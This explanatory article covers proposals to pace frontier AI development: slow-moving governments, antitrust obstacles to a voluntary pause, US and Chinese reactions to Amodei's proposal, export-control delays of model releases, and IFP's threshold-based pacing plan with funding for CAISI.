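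Slowing AI also requires governments to act, and they act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He therefore wants companies to set standards while legislators work on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies for a jointly negotiated pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

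A voluntary slowdown is also hard to agree on, because each company loses ground if it slows down and its rivals don't. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that US antitrust law might forbid companies to agree on a pause. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto Romero's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later in September, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller commitment.

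Governments can sometimes act quickly with powers they already have. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and concerns among US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reports. But delaying a release doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research, where the signatories of the July letter expect the acceleration.

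IFP proposes a more selective version of pacing. The government would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. It would then give companies that crossed them incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, protection against new threats, or wider use of existing AI. This could delay dangerous uses while bringing protective ones forward, which a general slowdown would not do. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Setting the thresholds would be difficult, since IFP says policymakers are poorly equipped to measure the pace of change.

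For that reason IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. Its earlier proposal combined that budget with a staff of 184. CAISI would place some staff inside AI companies, advise senior officials directly and write guidelines in advance for a period of very rapid progress. IFP calls $84 million a minimum because managing a real response would probably take far more money and staff.
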